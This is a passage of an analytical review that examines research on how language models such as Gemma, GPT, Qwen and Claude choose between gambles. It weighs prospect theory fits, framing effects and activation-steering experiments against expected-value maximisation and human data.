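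Part of the difference could come from the question. Someone who pays $40 to play and wins nothing has lost $40, but someone choosing between two free gambles can't lose anything. A loss-averse chooser would therefore offer less for a gamble than the sure amount it rates as equally good. A model may also give round numbers more often when asked for prices, which would make the map look coarse.

The map is also limited to Gemma's immediate answers, because the experiment did not let it reason first. GPT-4o followed expected value much more closely when it reasoned step by step, and Gemma might do the same. Its contours would then be close to straight lines with a slope of 1.

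#### Would people match the theories?

Zhu and colleagues compared Gemma with theories of human choice, but not with a map of people's choices. This matters because individual people may not match the theories either. *Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) tested all the axioms of expected utility theory on individual people. One axiom, independence, makes the indifference curves straight and parallel. Theories developed in response to Allais relax independence but keep ordering, which requires a complete and consistent ranking of the gambles, and monotonicity, which requires choosing better odds over worse ones. For the vast majority of participants, violations of independence were small compared with violations of ordering, monotonicity or both.

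A person whose choices were this inconsistent might also produce a map that matches neither theory, so Gemma's mismatch doesn't show that it chooses differently from people. Showing a difference would require a human map made with the same gambles and number of choices.

#### One model family

The only other model that Zhu and colleagues tested was the smaller Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. They report its choices and ratings of risks, but no second map. The model took the risky option with 100% probability in all four standard choices from the fourfold pattern, whereas people tend to take it in only two. In their sample prompt for these choices, the gamble is option A. If they kept that order throughout, a habit of answering "A" could produce the same result.

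### From gambles to everyday risks

Zhu and colleagues wanted the map mainly as a tool for changing Gemma's behaviour. A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer adds to a long list of numbers, the activations, and passes it on to the next. Zhu and colleagues asked Gemma to describe in one word how much each gamble appealed to it and recorded the activations. They then fitted a regression that predicted a gamble's density on the map from these activations. The regression coefficients form a list of the same length as the activations, which serves as a direction in which to push them:

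steered activations = original activations + c × direction

Zhu and colleagues scaled the direction to a length of 1 and varied the multiplier c from −900 to 900. They expected a positive c to make Gemma more willing to take risks and a negative c to make it more cautious.

It did so in the four standard choices. A direction built from the certainty equivalents also worked, while one built by contrasting words such as "danger" and "safety" had little effect. Two of the four choices involve losses, although the map contains only gains, so the effect carried over to a kind of gamble that wasn't used to find the direction. But Zhu and colleagues report these results as changes from Gemma's unsteered probabilities, so we can't tell from them whether Gemma shows the fourfold pattern without steering.

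They then asked Gemma to rate 150 everyday risks, such as bungee jumping, betting on horses and passing off someone else's work as one's own, from 1 (not risky) to 7 (extremely risky). Directions built from the map shifted these ratings too, more than either alternative did. Steering with these directions also changed how Gemma completed sentences such as "I think riding a motorcycle". It called riding exhilarating under positive steering and wrote that riding is not for everyone under negative steering. Zhu and colleagues illustrate the differences in wording with examples and word clouds but do not measure them.

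It is less clear whether this reveals a shared representation of risk. Zhu and colleagues computed a separate direction for each layer and used the layer that gave the largest effect. For the map-based method, that was layer 39 for choices and layer 8 for ratings. So the same procedure affected both tasks, but through different directions in different layers.

The directions from the two ways of measuring Gemma's preferences also differed in the early layers. Their correlation was −0.63 at layer 1 and 0.04 at layer 10, and reached 0.64 only at layer 41. If both had captured the same attitude to risk, they should have been similar at the depth where the map-based direction affected ratings most.

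A simpler possible explanation for the effect on ratings is that the direction stands for "this is good" rather than "risk is acceptable". The regression predicts how strongly Gemma favours a gamble, and the most attractive gambles in this triangle are probably those with a high chance of $100. Steering towards "good" would make gambles seem more appealing and motorcycles more exhilarating. It would also explain why steering changed moral wording. Gemma described stealing a cable connection as a fairly minor offence under positive steering and as unethical under negative steering. Zhu and colleagues could have separated the two explanations by testing whether the direction also changes ratings of good or bad things that involve no risk.

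Steering is nonetheless better evidence than a regression alone, because a model's activations can contain information that doesn't control its choices. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied Gemma 3 4B's choices after a gain or loss that was either settled or still open, a difference that affects how much risk people take next. They found a direction in the activations that distinguished settled outcomes from open ones, even in new prompts. But when they steered along it, the median change in the model's wagers was zero at every strength.

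Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, ran a stricter test on four other open models. They built directions from each model's own decisions in two games, one about turning over cards and one about pumping up a balloon. In both games, going further brings a larger reward but risks losing it. They compared the directions' effects with those of random directions, a control that Zhu and colleagues don't report. In the game the directions were built from, their median effect was 42 times the standard deviation of the random directions' effects. On questionnaires about personality and willingness to take everyday risks, it was 1.8 times, which is within the range they attribute to chance. In the other game, the directions kept 7% of their effect.

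These results don't directly contradict the ones from Gemma 2, because rating the risk of bungee jumping is different from saying whether one would do it. Kocielnik and colleagues also used the same layers for games and questionnaires instead of picking the best layer for each. Still, a direction found in one risky task clearly doesn't always work in another, even when both involve actual choices.

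The Gemma 2 result therefore suggests, at most, that one model's answers about gambles and about everyday risks depend partly on related activations. Such transfer between tasks could occur in a model whose attitudes are nothing like a person's. Even a strict expected-value maximiser needs some internal measure of how good a gamble is, and altering that measure might well change its answers about everyday risks such as riding a motorcycle.

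## Prospect theory tested in written scenarios and in lotteries

Zhu and colleagues judged by eye that prospect theory did not describe one small model. Two other studies from 2025 covered more models. They asked different questions, and their conclusions sound like opposites. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, tested whether models take more risk when a written scenario describes losses, and reports that prospect theory often anticipates how language models handle risky decisions. Wang and colleagues fitted the theory's formulas to choices between lotteries, and originally titled their paper *Prospect Theory Fails for LLMs*.

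### Seven scenarios with equal expected values

In Payne's scenarios, the model plays the head of a company considering a merger, a professional changing careers, a coach in the last two minutes of a championship game, or the leader of a state in a dispute over islands, a border or a trade route. The border scenario has an English and a French version. The model always has three options: 0.5 points for certain, a 50% chance of 1 point, or a 25% chance of 2 points. The points stand for things such as market share or territory, and every option is worth 0.5 points on average.

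Each scenario has two versions, or frames. In the gain frame of the merger scenario, the company has an opportunity to strengthen its position. In the loss frame, rivals are taking its clients, and the points measure how much further decline the company prevents. Prospect theory predicts more gambling in the loss frame.

Payne ran each version 25 times on five models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with and without its reasoning mode. The models also explained their decisions. Payne scored the options 0, 1 and 2 from safest to riskiest and compared the average scores in the two frames. The table's percentages combine all five models, and its last two columns count the models whose scores differed significantly between frames.

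| Scenario | Safest option, gain frame | Safest option, loss frame | Models taking more risk under losses | Models taking less risk under losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business merger | 62% | 66% | 0 | 2 |
| Career change | 42% | 87% | 0 | 5 |
| Championship game | 89% | 8% | 5 | 0 |
| Islands | 55% | 24% | 3 | 0 |
| Border dispute | 68% | 25% | 4 | 0 |
| Trade route | 82% | 88% | 0 | 1 |
| Border dispute in French | 40% | 25% | 2 | 0 |

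Of the 35 combinations of model and scenario, 14 show a significant shift in the direction that prospect theory predicts, 8 show one in the opposite direction, and 13 show no significant shift. The predicted shift therefore occurs often, but in less than half of the combinations.

The shifts also vary a lot in size. The average score rose by 1.67 out of a possible 2 in the championship game, compared with 0.43 in the English border dispute. Two civilian scenarios, the championship and the career decision, had larger effects than any military one, although in the career scenario the average score fell under losses, by 0.51. The scores therefore don't support Payne's claim, made in the summary, that military scenarios produced far larger framing effects than civilian ones.

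Models that reasoned before answering were no less affected by the frames. According to Payne, o3 correctly worked out the expected values in about 85% of its military decisions, yet it still took significantly more risk under losses in the island and border disputes. The three options have the same expected value, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer any of them. Even a strict expected-value maximiser could therefore show these framing effects, depending on how it broke the tie.

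### Is the frame in the language?

Payne argues that models acquired human habits of judgment along with human language, and that the wording of a scenario determines which habit they use. The argument is based on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of language games, in which the meaning of words depends on the activity they belong to. In this view, models act like a losing gambler when a scenario is about sport and like a responsible statesman when it is about diplomacy. In the English-language disputes between states, the models chose the riskiest option, escalation, only once. Payne adds that a model that had merely memorised "gamble more when losing" from psychology papers should have followed the rule in every scenario.

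But the scenarios differ in more than their language. In the gain frame of the championship, the game is tied, and the safest option guarantees a lead of half a point. If any lead wins the title, that option wins for certain, while the others win half or a quarter of the time. In the loss frame, the team is 15 points behind, and even the best outcome only prevents the opponent from scoring 2 more. A coach who cares only about the title would play safe when tied and try something desperate when 15 points behind. GPT-4o gave roughly this explanation when it chose the all-out attack. The largest effect in the study could therefore arise without a special attitude to losses.

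The other frames change the facts too. In the career scenario, the loss frame describes widespread layoffs, which are a good reason to take a guaranteed job in a stable field. In the border dispute, the loss frame describes occupied land that rightfully belongs to the model's state, while the gain frame describes a chance to expand into disputed territory. Many people who would send troops to recover land that is rightfully theirs would not send them to expand into disputed territory.

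The French border dispute is a better test of the effect of language because it is a translation of the English one. The framing effect was smaller in French for all five models, and for Gemini it reversed, though not significantly. Almost all of the difference came from the gain frame, where the share choosing to negotiate fell from 68% in English to 40% in French. In the loss frame, it was 25% in both languages. So language can affect choices even when the facts stay the same, at least in this scenario.

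Payne also removed the story and gave GPT-4o and o3 the three options in mathematical notation, with a starting point either at zero or below it. When the models were free to call the options equally good, o3 did so in all 200 runs and GPT-4o in 196. When they had to choose, both always took the certain 0.5 from either starting point. Payne concludes that framing effects disappear without natural language.

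But the notation included a value function, V(Δ) = Δ, and the models were asked for the action with the highest expected value of V. Following those instructions meant being risk neutral and valuing a gain the same wherever they started, so "All three are equal" was the correct answer. A fairer test would present only the amounts and probabilities and let the model decide how much it values them. The forced choices are more informative, because the notation gives no reason to prefer certainty. o3 called the risk-free option a natural tie-breaker.

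### The same facts in opposite words

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, avoided most of these problems by writing each scenario in both a gain and a loss frame without changing the facts. In one scenario, an outbreak threatens 600 people. The safe programme's certain outcome is described as 200 people saved in the gain version and 400 people dying in the loss version. The risky programme has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. The other scenarios concern a reserve fund, equipment in a storm and a forest fire. The fund and fire scenarios give the chance of success only as a range from 10% to 50%.

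The six models answered without reasoning first. Chandramouli and Gernand also let them read up to four of seven information cards about the options before choosing. The gap in the table is the share of safe choices in the gain frame minus the share in the loss frame, in percentage points.

| Model | Safe choices, gain frame | Safe choices, loss frame | Gap without cards | Gap with up to four cards |
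|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |

Without cards, every model shifted a lot in the direction prospect theory predicts. This supports Payne's main result better than Payne's own scenarios do.

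The size of the gap is much less dependable than its direction. Chandramouli and Gernand paraphrased the scenarios twice, and the gap varied by 7 to 50 points across the three wordings, depending on the model. The cards narrowed most of the gaps, but most of their details counted against the gamble, so they may simply have pushed the models towards the safe option.

The two outbreak versions may also not be equivalent, because "200 people are saved" doesn't state what happens to the other 400, while "400 people will die" does. Payne cites experiments by Mandel in which the classic framing effect in people largely disappeared once Mandel accounted for how they interpreted such numbers. With cards, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o chose the safe option at least 96.7% of the time in every scenario except the outbreak worded as deaths, where the figures were 73% and 66%. That scenario closely resembles a famous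 problem by Tversky and Kahneman, so the models may have recognised it.

A comparison with 198 students doesn't settle whether people react as strongly. The students who read at most one card made the safe choice 19 percentage points more often under gains than under losses. But they always saw the outbreak and the fund first, framed as gains, and then the storm and the fire, framed as losses, so the topic or the order could explain the difference.

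### An earlier attempt to measure the parameters

A shift in choices between frames is one prediction of prospect theory. Testing the whole theory requires estimating its parameters and checking whether a single set of them predicts choices across many gambles. *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) took the first step, estimating the parameters.

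They used three lists of lottery pairs that the economists Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen developed for a study in Vietnam. In the first list, option A is always a 30% chance of 20 and a 70% chance of 5. Option B is a 10% chance of a prize that grows from 34 in the first row to 850 in the last, and a 90% chance of 2. Most people start with A and switch to B once the prize is big enough, and the row where they switch helps to estimate their parameters. The second list does the same with higher probabilities, and the third mixes gains with losses to measure lambda.

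Jia and colleagues ran the lists 300 times on each of three models. The table gives their average estimates, with their measure of risk aversion converted into the exponent of the value function. Their weighting formula differs from the one with gamma, but a parameter below 1 again means that the model gives too much weight to small probabilities.

| Chooser | Exponent | Weighting parameter | Lambda |
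|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.40 | 1.18 | 1.48 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.69 | 0.76 | 6.32 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.50 | 0.88 | 2.33 |
| Human sample | 0.52 | 0.69 | 3.47 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that the models generally resemble people, though to varying degrees. But their prompts asked only for the number of the row where the model would switch, so a model could not choose A, then B, then A again. They estimated three parameters from the three answers in each run, which left no data for testing the theory.

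The estimates also changed when the prompt described a person whose preferences the model should consider. When the description gave randomly chosen details such as age, sex and education, Claude's lambda fell from 6.32 to 2.60. GPT-4 Turbo's weighting parameter fell from above 1 to below it, while Gemini's rose from below 1 to above it.

### Fitting the theory to 35 lottery pairs

Wang and colleagues used the same three lists with roughly doubled amounts, but presented each of the 35 pairs separately, in random order. The model had to pick the safer option, K, or the riskier one, U. They asked about each pair 256 times, which gave 8,960 choices per model and a measured probability of choosing K for each pair. They then looked for the values of the exponent, lambda and gamma that made the observed choices most likely.

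One of two measures of how well the fitted theory works is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and the actual share of K choices. If the theory predicts 70% for a pair and the model chose K 60% of the time, the error for that pair is 0.10. Wang and colleagues consider a fit unreliable if the mean absolute error is above 0.20.

This threshold is lenient. Predicting 50% for every pair would pass it for any model whose actual shares all lie between 30% and 70%. That is why they also use McFadden's pseudo-R-squared:

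R² = 1 − L(prospect theory) / L(coin flip)

L is the log-likelihood, the sum of the log probabilities that a theory assigned to the model's choices. A theory that does no better than a coin flip scores 0, and one that predicts every choice with certainty scores 1. Wang and colleagues require a score of at least 0.10.

| Chooser | Exponent | Lambda | Gamma | Mean absolute error | R² | Meets both thresholds |
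|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference values | 0.670 | 2.630 | 0.685 | – | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.585 | 0.010 | 0.753 | 0.332 | 0.092 | no |
| Mistral 7B | 0.534 | 0.570 | 0.577 | 0.155 | 0.132 | yes |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.429 | 0.010 | 3.645 | 0.047 | 0.116 | yes |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.503 | 1.909 | 0.896 | 0.257 | 0.067 | no |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.598 | 1.213 | 0.867 | 0.161 | 0.225 | yes |

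So the theory meets the thresholds for three of the five models. The original title overstated this result. According to the revised paper, the theory's reliability depends on the model and on how the prompt expresses uncertainty.

#### Passing the test without resembling people

Qwen2.5 7B has by far the smallest error, but its parameters are very different from a person's. Its lambda of 0.01 means a loss counts for a hundredth as much as an equal gain, though 0.01 seems to be the lowest value the fitting procedure allowed. Its gamma of 3.645 gives a 10% chance a weight of about 0.0003, compared with 0.17 at the human gamma.

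In the first list, for example, option K is a 30% chance of $40 and a 70% chance of $10, worth $19 on average. Option U is a 10% chance of a large prize and a 90% chance of $5. As the prize grows from $68 to $1,700, the expected value of U rises from $11.30 to $174.50. With the human parameters, Wang and colleagues' formulas predict that the chance of choosing K falls from 84% to almost zero. With the parameters for Qwen2.5 7B, they predict a 67% chance for both the smallest and the largest prize.

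The fitted theory describes a model that mildly favours the safer option and whose choices barely depend on the prize. Prospect theory can fit this pattern by giving the prize almost no weight, and since the predictions are accurate, the model passes. The 14B model, by contrast, has the most human-like lambda of the five, but that value means little because the theory predicts the model's choices badly.

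The R² threshold is also flawed because R² partly measures how decisive a model is. If a model chooses K 90% of the time in every pair and the theory predicts exactly 90%, R² is 0.53. If both figures are 60%, the predictions are just as accurate but R² is only 0.03. A model that is close to indifferent between most options will therefore fall below the threshold even if prospect theory describes it perfectly. Comparing prospect theory with a simple rival, such as a rule that always predicts the model's overall rate of choosing K, would be a better test of whether the theory adds anything.

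The narrow confidence intervals show how precise the estimates would be if prospect theory were true, not how well it fits the models' choices. Wang and colleagues calculated them from artificial choices that they generated with the fitted theory. For Llama, the interval for the exponent runs only from 0.578 to 0.592, although the theory's predictions differ from the model's choice rates by 33 percentage points on average.

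#### Curvature or noise?

All five exponents are between 0.43 and 0.60, which Wang and colleagues interpret as risk aversion. But their choice rule has no separate parameter for decisiveness, so a low exponent can also be a sign of inconsistent choices.

In the first pair in the list, with a prize of $68, a risk-neutral chooser values K at 19 and U at 11.3. Their rule turns this difference of 7.7 into a probability of more than 99.9% of choosing K. A model that is risk neutral but inconsistent might choose K only 78% of the time. The rule has no parameter for noise, but lowering the exponent shrinks the difference in value, and an exponent of 0.5 gives 78%. The fit would then make the model look risk averse because it was inconsistent. Larger prizes would help to separate the two explanations, but only if the fit included a parameter for each.

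### Phrases in place of numbers

People rarely state probabilities as percentages in conversation, so Wang and colleagues also tested phrases such as "highly likely". They first measured the probability each phrase stood for in each model. The model chose between two chances of winning $100, one given as a percentage (5%, 15% and so on up to 95%) and the other as a phrase. The phrase matches the percentage at which the model would choose each option half the time. For example, if the model chooses the percentage option in 40% of runs when the chance is 65%, and in 60% of runs when it is 75%, the phrase matches 70%. Because both options pay the same prize, the match does not depend on how the model values money.

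The table shows some of the results, in percent. The human values come from a 2024 study by Belem and others.

| Chooser | "highly likely" | "likely" | "uncertain" | "unlikely" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 | 42 | 35 | 33 |
| Mistral 7B | 68 | 58 | 48 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67 | 5 | 36 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 55 | 42 | 29 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 95 | 65 | 3 | 3 |
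| GPT-5-Mini | 71 | 50 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61 | 46 | 3 | 3 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that the models mostly rank the phrases in a sensible order. Qwen2.5 7B is an exception because it treats "likely" as a much smaller chance than "unlikely".

Many of the matches are far below the human ones, but the models may not be misunderstanding the words. A model might interpret "uncertain" as something like 50% and still choose a stated 5% because it avoids options with unclear odds, as people often do. The method can't separate how a model interprets a phrase from how strongly it avoids vagueness.

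Wang and colleagues then replaced the percentages in the lotteries with phrases and fitted the theory again. They chose a pair of phrases for each pair of probabilities and rescaled the two matching percentages to add up to 100%. This worked well in all five open models for the 30% and 70% chances, but in only two for the 10% and 90% chances. In Qwen2.5 32B, "somewhat likely" and "almost certain" matched 46% and 97.5%, which were rescaled to 32% and 68%. The new fit used the rescaled values, but the model was no longer facing the original lottery.

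The combination is also confusing. A person told that they were somewhat likely to win $68 and almost certain to win $5 might reasonably expect to win both. A model that understood the offer this way would choose differently even if its attitude to risk were the same.

The next table shows the parameters after phrases replaced the percentages in both options, with the original lambda and gamma in brackets.

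| Model | Lambda | Gamma | Mean absolute error | R² | Meets both thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.010 (0.010) | 1.478 (0.753) | 0.155 | 0.335 | yes |
| Mistral 7B | 0.267 (0.570) | 1.332 (0.577) | 0.075 | 0.130 | yes |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.000 (0.010) | 0.987 (3.645) | 0.157 | 0.032 | no |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.531 (1.909) | 1.742 (0.896) | 0.157 | 0.336 | yes |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.815 (1.213) | 0.664 (0.867) | 0.256 | 0.088 | no |

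Replacing percentages with phrases changed the result for four of the five models. Llama and Qwen2.5 14B fail with percentages and pass with phrases, while the 7B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5 do the reverse. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models behave more as prospect theory predicts, and recommend models with at least 14 billion parameters for systems that rely on the theory. These results don't support that advice, because the 14B and 32B models each fail with one of the two formats.

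Some of the change in the estimates probably comes from the fitting rather than from the models' preferences. In one condition, phrases replaced the percentages only in option K of the two lists without losses. The pairs that measure loss aversion stayed the same, but Mistral's lambda fell from 0.57 to 0.01. For Qwen2.5 7B, the confidence interval for lambda in this condition runs from 0.01 to 4, apparently the whole range the fitting allowed. Its choices therefore provide almost no information about how it treats losses.

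#### What people would have done

The human reference values come from people who saw percentages. Nobody gave the version with phrases to a matched group of people, so we don't know whether human parameters would have changed as well. They might have, since people differ in what they mean by "likely". Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and say their results do not show a general difference between models and humans.

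The results also apply only to models that aren't allowed to work out the answer. Wang and colleagues switched off reasoning in the open models and told the closed ones not to calculate expected values, because they wanted quick, intuitive answers like the ones economists ask people for. Someone using a model for financial advice would normally let it calculate, and its choices could then be quite different.

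### How far the two results conflict

Payne's main result is about a reversal between gains and losses. Wang and colleagues used 28 pairs of options in which every outcome is a gain and 7 in which each option mixes a gain with a loss. None of their pairs offers a choice between pure losses, so their data can't confirm or refute the reversal.

Payne's scenarios can't establish the whole theory. They use the same three sets of odds throughout, and prospect theory predicts something more specific for these than a shift towards risk. With the 1992 median parameters, the certain 0.5 points has a value of 0.54, the 25% chance of 2 points is almost level at 0.54, and the 50% chance of 1 point comes last at 0.42. If the outcomes are losses instead, and doing nothing would lose 2 points, the 25% chance of avoiding the whole loss comes first. The middle option, with 50% odds, is never the best. Yet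 the models chose it three quarters of the time in the loss frames of the island dispute and the English border dispute. They may have chosen it because it meant responding with force without starting a war, and the theory's formulas have no term for that.

A model can therefore take more risk under losses, as Payne found, and still make choices that prospect theory predicts badly, as Wang and colleagues found for some models. Greater risk-taking under losses is a single qualitative prediction, and many theories with a reference point could make it.

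Payne's data count against the claim that models have human risk attitudes in the form that prospect theory gives them, although the studies do conflict if Payne's results are meant to support that claim. All five models took less risk under losses in the career scenario and more under losses in the championship game. If the frames differ only in whether the points are gains or losses, no single set of parameters produces both results, because the amounts and odds are identical. If the facts differ too, the scenarios don't isolate the effect of losses. Wang and colleagues had a similar problem when phrases replaced percentages and the parameters changed.

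An experimenter could test both claims on the same models by offering lotteries with only losses, at several probabilities and with unequal expected values. Each lottery would appear in two wordings that state the same facts. If a model's preferences followed a stable version of prospect theory, one set of parameters would fit all its choices.

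## Reasoning and conversational models choosing from stated odds and from past outcomes

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik ran part of that test in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*. They offered 20 language models choices between pure losses as well as between pure gains, with several probabilities and unequal expected values, and gave the same choices to 360 people in the United States. The models split into two groups, neither of which chose much like people. Reasoning models mostly took the option with the higher expected value, while conversational models followed expected value much less closely.

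### Three pairs of gambles

The experiment uses only three pairs of gambles. The table shows them as gains, along with the option an expected-value maximiser would choose and the option prospect theory predicts with the 1992 median parameters.

| Pair | Option A | Option B | Expected values | Expected-value maximiser | Prospect theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 pair | 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 and $32.64 | A | A |
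| $5,000 pair | 80% chance of $5,000 | sure $3,500 | $4,000 and $3,500 | A | B |
| $7 pair | 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 and $0.80 | B | A |

In the loss versions, the chooser loses these amounts, and both predictions reverse in every pair. The pairs resemble classic problems from psychology, but Ge and colleagues changed the numbers so that models would be less likely to recognise them.

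Each pair came in several versions, with either option first. The model answered with a letter alone, or with a letter and either one sentence of explanation or a brief mathematical explanation. The odds appeared either as percentages or as a history, a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs that a computer had drawn at those odds. An 80% chance of $5,000 might appear as sixteen payoffs of $5,000 and four of nothing.

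Each model answered 324 questions ten times each. Only 36 of these questions stated the odds, because every pair came with eight different histories.

### Two clusters

For each question, Ge and colleagues recorded how often each chooser picked a given option, then correlated these shares between choosers. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro formed the reasoning cluster, and GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 formed the conversational one. Correlations were above 0.8 within each cluster and typically 0.6 or lower between the two.

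The reasoning models' choices correlated with those of an expected-value maximiser at 0.86 to 1, and the conversational models' choices at less than 0.5. Of the seven models, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest correlation with people's choices, at only 0.42. The reasoning models resembled people less than the conversational models did.

People's choices had a correlation of just 0.14 with the expected-value maximiser's, but Ge and colleagues say they chose gambles on which people depart from expected value, so the low figure doesn't show that people generally ignore it. In the much larger choices13k collection, people usually preferred the gamble with the higher expected value. The reasoning models would probably have looked more like people on a broader set of gambles.

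Random variation may also have lowered the correlations with people. According to the instructions, each participant answered six questions. If participants were spread evenly over all the pairs, histories and orders, each version got about 20 answers, and a share based on 20 answers can easily be off by 11 percentage points. The models may therefore resemble people somewhat more closely than the correlation of 0.42 suggests.

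A group of people can also look indecisive even if each person in it is consistent. If 60% of people always take the sure amount and 40% always gamble, their combined choices split the same way as those of one model that takes the sure amount in 60% of its answers to the same question. Ge and colleagues found people less decisive than the models, and some of that difference could be disagreement between people. Asking each participant the same question several times would show how much.

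### Order and framing

The order of the options strongly affected the conversational models' answers but barely changed those of the reasoning models. This could explain much of the split between the two groups. If two models both tend to answer "A" whatever the gambles are, their answers will correlate highly with each other but only weakly with those of people or an expected-value maximiser, whose preferences don't depend on position. The conversational models' answers show roughly this pattern. Averaging each model's answers over the two orders before correlating them would show how much of the conversational cluster remains.

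Conversational models also scored badly on a test of gain and loss framing, on which people did better. The score for framing is

consistency = 1 − average of |P(A as a gain) − (1 − P(A as a loss))|

It assumes that a chooser who prefers A to B when the amounts are gains will prefer B to A when they are losses, so the reversal that Payne looked for in written scenarios counts here as perfect consistency. Both an expected-value maximiser and a person who follows prospect theory make this reversal.

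Choosers lose points for picking the same option in both versions, whether they do so because they are cautious about both gains and losses or because they always answer "A". Always answering "A" gives the lowest possible score for both order and framing, so the framing result may partly repeat the order result. It doesn't show that conversational models are more prone than people to the framing effects in prospect theory.

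People's better score is also hard to interpret. If half of the participants always chose A and the other half always chose B, for both gains and losses, each participant would be inconsistent by this definition. But the group would get a perfect score, because 50% would choose A in both versions.

### Why prospect theory fits the reasoning models

Ge and colleagues fitted prospect theory to the choices with stated odds, leaving out lambda and letting the decisiveness parameter differ between gains and losses. The table shows the results, including the correlation between the fitted theory's predictions and the actual choices.

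| Chooser | Exponent | Gamma | Decisiveness, gains | Decisiveness, losses | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 1,000 | 802 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 832 | 711 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.84 | 815 | 857 | 0.96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 221 | 244 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.86 | 0.82 | 181 | 149 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 0.89 | 27 | 42 | 0.87 |
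| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 2.17 | 205 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 96 | 0.01 | 0.79 |

Prospect theory, a theory of human choice, fits the least human-like models best because expected-value maximisation is a special case of it. If the exponent and gamma are both 1, the value of a gamble is its expected value, and if decisiveness is also very high, the chooser takes the better option almost every time. Any model that reliably maximises expected value will therefore fit the theory almost perfectly, even if it shows none of the distortions that Tversky and Kahneman introduced the theory to explain.

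Conversational models may fit less well because the order of the options affects their choices, not because they have an unusual attitude to risk. The formulas predict the same choice whichever option comes first. If a model takes the gamble 90% of the time in one order and 10% in the other, the formulas can do no better than predict 50% for both. A theory would need a term for the position of the options to describe such a model.

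### Two sets of human parameters from the same answers

Ge and colleagues also fitted the standard version of prospect theory, which has lambda and a single decisiveness parameter. The estimates for people changed completely.

| Version | Exponent | Gamma | Lambda | Decisiveness | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.04 | 0.13 | 66 | 0.49 | 0.004 |
| Separate decisiveness for gains and losses | 0.87 | 0.79 | – | 96 and 0.01 | 0.004 |

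With the standard estimates, people would hardly care about the amounts, because $5,000 would be worth only 1.4% more to them than $3,500. A gamma of 0.13 even gives a 10% chance more weight than a 20% chance. With the other estimates, people's exponent and gamma look much like the models'. Both sets of estimates have the same reported errors, so how well they fit gives no reason to prefer either set.

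Ge and colleagues attribute the difference to lambda. In choices between pure losses, lambda acts as a second decisiveness parameter, much as it did for the simulated travellers. Doubling lambda and halving decisiveness leaves the prediction unchanged, so the two can't be estimated separately from the loss pairs alone (an identification problem).

But this can't be the whole explanation, because the experiment also has gain pairs. Lambda plays no part in those, so they measure decisiveness separately, and the loss pairs can then determine lambda. As long as no gamble mixes gains with losses, the two versions are really the same model, with

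decisiveness for losses = λ × decisiveness for gains

Apart from the limits on the parameter values, the two versions can make the same predictions. The exponent and gamma must therefore have changed because the fitting procedure reached a different solution, not because one version describes people better.

With only three pairs, very different parameters can produce the same choices. GPT-5.1's estimated exponent is 0.87 and its estimated gamma is 0.81, but neither estimate falls within its 95% confidence interval (1.28 to 1.35 for the exponent and 1.14 to 1.22 for gamma). The estimates and the values in the intervals both favour the option with the higher expected value in all three pairs, as do an exponent and gamma of exactly 1. We therefore can't tell from GPT-5.1's choices whether it distorts probabilities slightly in one direction, slightly in the other, or not at all.

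Nearly identical parameters can also predict different choices. People's exponent of 0.87 and gamma of 0.79 are almost the same as GPT-5.1's, which Ge and colleagues take as a sign of similar risk preferences. But when the choice is between a sure $3,500 and an 80% chance of $5,000, GPT-5.1's parameters favour the gamble and people's favour the sure amount. With an exponent of 0.87, $3,500 is worth 0.733 times as much as $5,000. The 80% chance gets a weight of 0.737 with GPT-5.1's gamma and 0.727 with people's, although the gammas differ by only 0.02.

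The confidence intervals for people are also extremely wide. The interval for the exponent runs from 0.32 to 3.59, which includes both strong risk aversion and strong risk seeking. We can't estimate the human parameters from these answers precisely enough to tell whether a model shares them.

### Mathematical training or calculation before the answer

Three pairs of open models offer some evidence about why some models follow expected value and others don't, because the two models in each pair come from the same family and are the same size. The table again covers the choices with stated odds.

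| Model | Version | Decisiveness, gains | Decisiveness, losses | Correlation with fitted theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | instruction-tuned | 57 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | mathematical | 1,000 | 403 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 30B | instruction-tuned | 56 | 0.01 | 0.57 |
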